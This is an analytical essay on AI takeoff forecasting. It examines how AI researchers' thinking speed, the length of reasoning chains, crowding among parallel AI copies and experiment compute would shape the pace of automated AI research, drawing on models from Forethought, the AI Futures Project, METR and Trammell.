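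Partial rollouts keep the data fresher by interrupting unfinished chains at each update and having the new version of the model continue them. The new version first has to process all the text so far, which takes longer as chains grow, and the finished chain is written by several versions of the model. To avoid both problems, Hu and colleagues let older versions finish the chains they started and assign new chains to the latest version.

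On 128 chips, their system processed 2.12 times as much training data per second as the synchronous method but only 1.11 times as much as partial rollouts, so partial rollouts already provided most of the gain. Hu and colleagues report that Meituan's own training, with a model of about 500 billion weights and thousands of chips, ran two to four times as fast overall with no loss of quality, though these are the company's figures. In a smaller test, the model learned somewhat more slowly when its data could be three versions old instead of one.

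Researchers are also looking for safer ways to train models on old data. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that stale rollouts can make updates erratic when the new model is much more likely than the old one to write the same text, and it proposes a weighting rule to limit the damage. Even so, *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that most large-scale reinforcement learning for language models is still synchronous. *RollPacker* (2025) says that developers choose synchronous training because they want the best possible model, and it tries to reduce the waiting by scheduling the questions differently. These results suggest that asynchronous training can make reinforcement learning two to four times faster with acceptable drawbacks, but nobody has shown that it works with chains that last for hours.

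### Large training runs

A company's main training run can last for months. During pre-training, when a model learns from existing text, chips can process many tokens in parallel, but each update still starts from the weights the previous one produced.

When research speeds up, a model becomes more outdated during a long training run. If progress in algorithms became ten times faster, a three-month run would span as much progress as 30 months did before, and the new model would be outdated before it was finished. The company could use some of its improvements to shorten training rather than to make the model better. With an algorithm that needs a tenth of the computing power, it could train a much better model in three months, or one as good as before in about nine days.

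*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* includes a version of its model that accounts for this choice. In this version, training time has to halve each time software progress doubles in speed, which uses up one doubling in software quality. If software quality would otherwise have to double five times before progress doubled in speed, it now has to double six times.

| Progress at the recent rate | Time available | Chance without retraining time | Chance with retraining time |
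|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year | 56% | 57% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year | 17% | 19% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months | 41% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months | 12% | 14% |

Surprisingly, the extra delay makes rapid progress slightly more likely in these results. One reason is that when progress slows, the company can let its training runs get longer again, so progress slows less sharply. The differences are also about as small as the variation between the paper's own runs, since its main results give 57% and 18% for the first two rows without retraining time.

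The result depends on the assumption that a company can always turn better software into shorter training. This is reasonable if the improvement reduces the total amount of computation, but reinforcement learning still might not get any faster. A method that needed half as many rollouts per batch would halve the number of chips needed, but the 1,000 updates in the earlier example would still take 23 days. To save time, the company would need shorter chains, fewer updates or faster token generation.

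### Would better experiments make thinking speed matter?

If experiments keep their present length, slow thinking costs little. But AI researchers may also find ways to shorten them, and then their own speed matters much more. For the team that does 40 hours of work between experiments, the number of cycles per week would be:

| Speed of the AI researchers | 48-hour experiments | 6-hour experiments | 1-hour experiments |
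|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times the team's speed | 2.4 | 6 | 7 |
| 8.3 times | 3.2 | 16 | 29 |
| 30 times | 3.4 | 23 | 72 |

The fastest researchers complete 1.4 times as many cycles as the slowest when experiments take 48 hours, and ten times as many when experiments take one hour. Long reasoning chains would therefore limit research speed more if AI made experiments much shorter.

A company could shorten some experiments, without making them smaller, by running them on more chips. If a 48-hour run can be split efficiently, eight times as many chips would finish it in six hours with the same total computation, though other projects would have to wait. Kokotajlo and Lifland list this as flexible prioritisation. Some work needs few chips. The researchers whom Forethought interviewed mentioned better prompts, software that helps a model use tools, and fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model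 to a particular task.

Smaller experiments are less certain to help. According to the interviews, writing the code is often the slowest part of a small experiment, so faster coding would let researchers run many more. But an idea that fails in a small model can work in a large one. One researcher suggested that training on human feedback might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it worked with GPT-3. If so, a laboratory that relied only on one-hour experiments would have missed it.

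Choosing better experiments also takes more thought. The AI researchers would have to read earlier results, look for flaws in each plan and monitor the runs. If this doubled the team's 40 hours of work, researchers at 1.8 times its speed would complete fewer than four cycles a week with one-hour experiments, rather than seven. Many copies could share some of the extra work, such as checking for bugs, but they can't choose the next experiment until they have the last result.

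Experiments on reasoning models consist largely of reasoning. Suppose rollouts take up 70% of the 48-hour run and the AI researchers work 8.3 times as fast as the team. Doubling the token rate of every model would then shorten the researchers' own work by 2.4 hours per cycle and the experiment by almost 17 hours.

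## How much do takeoff forecasts change if AI researchers think more slowly?

Suppose an AI company replaced each human researcher with 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times faster than a person. An equation from Forethought implies that AI software would then improve about 15 times as fast as before. If the systems thought only three times faster than people, it would improve about five times as fast. The slowdown is smaller if slower thinking frees chips for more copies, and it almost disappears if research depends mainly on computing power for experiments. Forecasters disagree about how much thinking speed matters because they disagree about how much computing power limits research and how well huge numbers of researchers can work at once.

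### Forethought's equation

To estimate how much ASARA would speed up progress at first, Davidson and Houlden use a standard economic equation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*:

**growth rate of software = L^α × C^(1−α) × S^(−β)**

Software here means everything besides extra computing power that improves AI, including algorithms, data and fine-tuning. *S* is the level of software, and β, as in Jones's model, reflects how improvements get harder to find. *L* is cognitive labour and *C* is computing power for experiments. The labour share, α, sets how much labour matters compared with computing power. When α is 0.5, they matter equally, so doubling labour alone raises the growth rate by 41%, while doubling both doubles it.

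Labour in turn depends on the number of researchers, *N*, and how fast each one works, *s*, both measured relative to the human staff:

**L = s × N^λ**

The crowding exponent, λ, applies only to the number of researchers. Putting the two equations together, and keeping computing power and the level of software fixed, gives

**initial speed-up = N^(αλ) × s^α**

Davidson and Houlden set α at 0.5 and λ at 0.6. With these values, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast (30^0.3), and having researchers think 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times as fast (30^0.5). Both changes together make progress about 15 times as fast.

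Faster thinking avoids the crowding penalty because it gives the same team more time. If everyone thinks 30 times faster, the team can do a month of thinking in a day, and each idea can still build on earlier ones. A team with 30 times as many people has to find 30 times as many things to do at once, and some of that work will overlap or have to wait. But the faster team can still run only one day's worth of experiments per day, so its research goes 5.5 times faster instead of 30.

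The *s* in the equation has to be the task speed-up, not the token-rate ratio.

Besides this equation, Davidson and Houlden used other methods, most of which gave speed-ups between 5 and 28. They settled on a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would probably have made the easiest improvements before ASARA arrived.

### Slower thinking and more copies

The table shows what the same equation gives for other speeds and numbers of copies. Only the 15.2 is Davidson and Houlden's own result. The speeds of 8.3 and 1.8 are the task speed-ups from the running example at 230 and 50 tokens per second.

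| AI systems per human researcher | Speed of each, relative to a person | Speed-up of software progress, λ = 0.6 | Speed-up, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 15.2 | 9.1 |
| 30 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 4.8 |
| 30 | 3 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| 30 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| 300 | 3 | 9.6 | 4.1 |
| 900 | 1 | 7.7 | 2.8 |

If the number of AI copies stays at 30, slowing their thinking tenfold cuts progress by a factor of 3.2, the square root of ten. That is a large change to a forecast, but AI researchers thinking at only 1.8 times human speed would still make software improve almost four times as fast as before, mainly because there are so many of them.

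The first row and the last two all involve 900 times as much thinking as the human staff did. If crowding is moderate (λ = 0.6), a company that trades speed for more copies until its AI researchers work at human speed sees its speed-up fall by half, from 15.2 to 7.7. If crowding is severe (λ = 0.3), the speed-up falls by 70%. If there were no crowding (λ = 1), the trade would not change the speed-up.

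Whether a company can trade speed for more AI researchers depends on why they are slow. They may be slow because the operator runs them in large batches, which lowers each researcher's token rate but raises total throughput. The slower of the two extremes in Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* gives a company 440 times as many researchers as the faster one, at a thirtieth of the speed. Under Forethought's equation, choosing the slower extreme would raise progress by 13% if λ is 0.6 but cut it by more than half if λ is 0.3.

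If the AI researchers are slow because each task takes ten times as many tokens, the chips are being used to generate those tokens and cannot run extra copies. The company's speed-up then drops from 15.2 to 4.8. It could drop further, because longer chains take up more memory. If that left room for only ten copies per human researcher instead of 30, the speed-up would be about 3.5.

Waiting for tools ties up less chip time, because the chips can work on other chains while one waits for a program to finish. The waiting chain's data still has to be kept somewhere.

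### From a speed-up to a date

Forethought's main forecast comes from a simulation that starts with the initial speed-up, after which better software produces more AI labour. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently been doubling every three months, where a doubling means any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies. At their median speed-up of 8, the first doubling after ASARA takes about 11 days. If the AI researchers thought a tenth as fast and their number stayed the same, the speed-up from the equation would fall to about 2.5, and the first doubling would take 36 days.

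In the simulation, halving the initial speed-up makes the entire process take twice as long. The difference is large enough to change the headline forecast. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power, so three years of overall progress count as six years of software progress. Those six years would take nine months at a steady 8 times the recent pace, but almost two and a half years at 2.5 times. Starting from the slower pace, progress would have to accelerate strongly to fit into one year.

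Whether progress accelerates depends on another quantity, *r*, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of software takes less time than the last, and if it is below 1, each takes longer. The median estimate of 1.2 comes from a series of rough adjustments to the value of about 1.4 found in an Epoch AI study of computer vision.

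One of these adjustments multiplies *r* by 1.45 to account for improvements made after a model's main training. Davidson and Houlden mention faster thinking as a possible, and potentially large, benefit of these improvements. Without this adjustment, their calculation would give an *r* of about 0.8, and progress would slow down after the initial jump instead of accelerating. Removing the whole adjustment overstates the effect of thinking speed, because the adjustment also covers gains from fine-tuning and better prompts. But the median *r* is close enough to 1 that a modest error could change whether progress accelerates.

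The simulation converts every improvement into an equivalent number of copies, so it cannot show what happens if thinking speed stops rising while the number of copies keeps growing. By the earlier equation, with λ at 0.6, doubling everyone's speed has the same effect as having 3.2 times as many copies.

Later gains may depend less on speed than the initial jump does. In the Greenblatt estimate that Davidson and Houlden use, a large explosion gives a company 1,000 times as many copies, but each copy thinks only four times faster. The extra copies would make progress 7.9 times as fast by the equation, and the extra speed would double that rate.

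### Three imaginary companies

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approach the question without an equation. They compare three companies that have the same total computing power but very different staff and deadlines:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
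| Quality of staff | All at the median of a leading AI company | The usual mix | All among the world's best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips × years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers work 50 times faster than people. In one calendar year, they do 50 years of thinking with one year's computing power.

Greenblatt, who wrote most of the essay, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves. He argues that if slowing researchers down reduces progress this much, speeding them up should bring a similar gain. He therefore expects AutomatedCorp to progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times.

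In Forethought's equation, multiplying or dividing researchers' speed by 50 changes the rate of progress by the same factor, in opposite directions. With α at 0.5 and severe crowding (λ = 0.3), the speed and number of AutomatedCorp's researchers would make progress 12.7 times as fast, before any gain from better researchers. If they worked at five times human speed instead of 50, progress would be 4 times as fast.

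Thinking speed also accounts for only part of the factor of 50. Greenblatt and Lifland count a factor of three for working day and night, so the researchers need to be only about 17 times as fast as a person hour for hour, and part of that comes from easier coordination. An AI that finished tasks five times as fast as a person and never stopped would count as 15 times as fast. With researchers that fast, AutomatedCorp would make progress about seven times as fast as NormalCorp.

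One objection is that speeding researchers up might help little, even if slowing them down would do severe harm. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of a wheat farm, where a hundredth of the usual water would ruin the harvest but a hundred times as much would hardly improve it. If AI companies already balance their spending on staff and chips, extra labour might also add little. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that the computing power available to researchers has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without making labour or chips useless, so today's balance is probably not special. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and who could use the same argument to wrongly doubt that thinking at human speed would help them.

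In the comments, one reader disputed the ten-million-fold figure, arguing that researchers need experiments close in size to the biggest current models. The number of such experiments has not grown much, he said, because the biggest models grew along with the chips. Someone then suggested that AI researchers could improve a smaller model instead. Training it with about a thousandth of the computing power might set them back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress, but that could be worthwhile if research on the smaller model went much faster.

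Another commenter pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s for every researcher and doesn't know how to use that many, because today's research methods developed around today's mix of people and chips. A SlowCorp that had always worked under those conditions would have automated much more of its testing and learned to finish training runs in a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but perhaps not ten times slower, and the matching estimate for AutomatedCorp would shrink too. This is a good objection because it attributes SlowCorp's troubles to a problem that a company with more labour wouldn't have.

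A third commenter kept returning to the time the machines need. A company with one week cannot complete a training run that takes months, and using ten times as many chips will not generally make the run ten times shorter. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore differences in machine time. This isolates the effect of faster researchers, but it leaves out one of the waits that would slow a real AutomatedCorp.

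Several readers doubted that the extra staff would help much. One suggested that 1,000 research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times over, and preferred a 10-fold estimate to a 20-fold one. Jonathan Mann, commenting on the AI Futures Project blog, expected conceptual bottlenecks that are hard to divide among many researchers. If they are right, AutomatedCorp depends even more on its 50-fold speed.

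### The square-root rule

The AI Futures Model converts the number of coders into an equivalent speed by adding up human and AI coding labour, measured in ordinary human coders, and taking the square root. A hundred times as many coders therefore count the same as the original coders working ten times faster. The AI Futures Project calls the 100 a parallel multiplier and the 10 a serial multiplier. With Kokotajlo's settings, the model reaches a serial multiplier of about 10 in May 2030.

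The difference between having more engineers and having faster ones matters even for present-day AI. The forecasters' median estimate was that AI was helping coders at the leading companies as much as having 80% more software engineers would, a parallel multiplier of 1.8. Making the existing engineers work 1.34 times as fast would give the same benefit.

The AI Futures model treats faster AI coders as if they were more coders working at human speed. Thirty AI coders at 30 times human speed count as 900 coders, and the model takes the square root to account for crowding, which gives a speed-up of 30. If the crowding penalty did not apply to speed, as in Forethought's equation, the same coders would give a speed-up of 164 (30 × √30). Replacing them with 900 coders at human speed would therefore leave the AI Futures forecast unchanged but remove most of the gain in Forethought's. Slower AI coders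 would lower the AI Futures forecast only if they also used more computing power per task, because the company would then get less labour from its chips.

The square-root rule makes a big difference in a scenario with as many AI researchers as *AI 2027*. In October 2027, OpenBrain has 330,000 of them thinking 57 times faster than people, so they do 1.6 million person-years of work that month. There are 3,300 times as many of them as in a human team of 100, which is equivalent to a 57-fold speed-up under the square-root rule. If their thinking speed also counts in full, the month equals about 270 years of work by that team. At a tenth of the thinking speed, it would equal 27 years.

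METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also converts automation into parallel labour before applying diminishing returns. If AI can do a fraction *f* of the work, human labour *L* becomes *L*/(1 − *f*), so 99% automation multiplies it by 100. To get that gain, people would have to spend all their time on the remaining 1% and never wait for the AI. If the AI took days to do its share, the gain would be smaller. In most of the model's 40 sample runs, AI reaches 99% automation by the early to mid 2030s.

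Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues start from an equation by Charles Jones in which research labour is also a single quantity, with no separate term for thinking speed.

### How well do we know the crowding exponent?

Forecasters use very different values of λ. The last column shows how much faster the original team would have to work to match a team 900 times its size.

| λ | Where it appears | Speed-up worth as much as 900 times the staff |
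|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Greenblatt and Lifland, for growth from 4,000 to 200,000 staff | 7.7 |
| 0.5 | AI Futures Model, for coding | 30 |
| 0.6 | Davidson and Houlden | 59 |
| 0.7 | Greenblatt and Lifland, for growth from 800 to 4,000 staff | 117 |

Little direct evidence supports any of these numbers. In the discussion of SlowCorp, one participant used an exponent of 0.4, roughly the harshest penalty he had heard of, which he believed came from studies of software engineering. At 0.4, he noted, having 50 times as many workers is worth only as much as a fivefold increase in speed. In another discussion, a forecaster put the exponent in his model between 0.1 and 0.3, which is a harsher penalty.

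The historical record can't separate the effect of crowding (λ) from the growing difficulty of finding ideas (β). Researchers can estimate *r*, which equals αλ/β in Forethought's model, from how fast software improved as the research workforce grew. But different values of λ and β can give the same *r*. With α at 0.5, *r* is 1.2 if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.25, or if λ is 0.3 and β is 0.125. Both pairs fit the same history, but 900 copies at human speed would make progress 7.7 times as fast under the first pair and 2.8 times as fast under the second.

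Davidson and Houlden allow for this uncertainty by varying the product αλ from 0.15 to 0.6. If α is 0.5, the lower end corresponds to a λ of 0.3. The upper end would require a λ of 1.2, meaning that researchers become more productive as their number grows, unless labour also matters more than Davidson and Houlden assume.

Results from human teams may also apply poorly to AI. Copies of one model can share code and notes immediately, but they may make the same mistakes. λ also depends on the agents' set-up. When a better test stopped Carlini's 16 agents from all fixing the same kernel bug, their effective λ rose from around zero without any change in the model.

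*Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, a forum post about Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, lowers the exponent λ from 0.7 to 0.1 and keeps everything else the same. This delays full automation by about five years under the model's best-guess settings, which had put it in 2040, and by two years under its aggressive settings, which had put it in 2027. The size of the delay depends on how much research remains for the larger workforce to do.

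### A ceiling on parallel work

Even a low λ allows unlimited progress if there are enough researchers. At 0.3, a thousand times as many researchers do eight times as much, and a million times as many do 63 times as much. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks this is implausible. In his model, Trammell limits the useful research effort to whichever is scarcer:

**effective research effort = the smaller of raw research effort and what parallelisation technology can use**

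Parallelisation technology is anything that helps people or machines divide research, carry out the parts at the same time and combine the results. Trammell's examples include an accurate simulator of a factory and Anthropic's agent teams. The technology available at any moment can use only a limited number of researchers, and adding more does nothing.

Suppose a laboratory starts with 100,000 AI researchers and tools that can coordinate a million. Each year, the number of researchers grows tenfold and the tools' capacity triples. The tools have ample capacity throughout the first year. By the end of the second, there are 10 million researchers, but the tools can coordinate only 9 million. A year later, there are 100 million researchers and the tools can coordinate 27 million, so nearly three-quarters of the researchers add nothing. An observer who estimated λ from the first year's data would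 not anticipate this limit.

Trammell works out how limits on parallelising research would affect a software intelligence explosion in three cases. If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as research effort, the limits never slow the explosion, and the usual models are right. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the rest of technology, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain steady exponential growth, automation may produce faster growth that does not keep accelerating.

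A company could not try every possible model at once and keep the best, however many chips it had. Trammell considers a model with 10 trillion weights. Even if each weight were a single bit, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, and light would take vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross the storage needed for them all. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and good choices depend on earlier results.

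Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, which could greatly raise the ceiling on parallel work when they first take over. He also lists gains that do not depend on adding researchers. AI systems could become smarter, and unlike human staff they would not leave to start competing companies. They could also become more varied. Trammell suspects that Einstein and Bohr, who thought differently, advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. Faster thinking is another such gain. A laboratory would rely on it more if the ceiling on parallel work were low, so long reasoning chains would then be a bigger problem.

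The argument shows that standard models leave out something important, but not how high the ceiling is. Trammell calls this an empirical question that researchers have barely studied. As a test, he proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a fixed time to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The results would show at what group size extra agents begin to repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination tools change that size. Because every group would start from the same code, the test would also separate the effect of crowding from that of ideas becoming harder to find. Giving some groups faster agents instead of more would measure the value of speed directly, which no forecast has yet been able to do.

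### The time around the loop

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), another Forethought paper, treats serial time explicitly, but as the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, from one AI system to the improved system it helps to build. This "generation time" includes thinking, experiments, training and anything else that has to happen in between. It can be decades for a new way of making chips, months for better pre-training, or seconds for a change to the software around a model.

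The paper explains the role of generation time with a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose digital researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, at which point speed becomes infinite in the model.

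If building the new chips also adds one month to each generation, and faster thinking can't shorten that month, the first ten doublings take four years and ten months. Each later doubling takes slightly more than a month, which is still extremely fast. The paper proves that no sequence of improvements, however large, can reach infinity in a finite time if the generation time has a minimum above zero. Many standard models omit this limit because they treat improvement as continuous.

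Nobody expects progress to become infinite, so the practical question is when it would stop accelerating. The paper finds it plausible that automation would shorten each generation until it approached a minimum length, after which progress would continue at a fast but steady exponential rate. Reasoning chains that can't be split up would contribute to that minimum, as would training runs. The paper suggests that governments could require companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning, to show how close the companies are to the minimum.

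### If experiments set the pace

All the figures from Forethought's equation assume an "elasticity of substitution" of 1 between labour and computing power, which means that more labour can always partly make up for a shortage of computing power. If the elasticity is lower, research needs the two in more nearly fixed proportions. The table shows the speed-up from 30 AI systems per human researcher if the elasticity is lower, with λ still at 0.6 and computing power held constant.

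| Elasticity | At 30 times human speed | At 3 times human speed | Most that any amount of labour could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.2 | 4.8 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2 |

In the last row, slowing the AI researchers down tenfold causes a loss of only about 4%. They already think of far more experiments than the chips can run, so a slower team would do almost as well. Anyone who thinks experiments limit progress this much has little reason to worry about long reasoning chains or to expect a fast takeoff. Davidson and Houlden cite Erdil and Matthew Barnett as sceptics who doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

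The AI Futures Model tends to support this view, because it is based on the assumptions that computing power for experiments will be the main bottleneck and that further gains in coding will matter less and less. Kokotajlo, an AI Futures Project co-author, is not sure this is right. In notes on the December 2025 version, he listed serial speed bottlenecks among the things he wanted to think more about.

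Companies might also change what they research. Lifland expects a company with vast amounts of AI labour to favour work that needs few experiments, a shift the model leaves out. In Forethought's equation, that would mean a higher labour share. If α rose from 0.5 to 0.8, 30 copies would make progress 78 times as fast if they thought at 30 times human speed, and 12 times as fast at three times human speed. Progress would be faster at either speed than with α at 0.5, but a tenfold loss of thinking speed would cut it by a factor of 6.3 instead of 3.2.

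The equation includes only the amount of computing power, so its result leaves out the slower rollouts caused by a lower token rate. In the extreme case where generating tokens is the entire critical path, cutting every model's token rate to a tenth would make research take ten times as long, however many copies the company ran.
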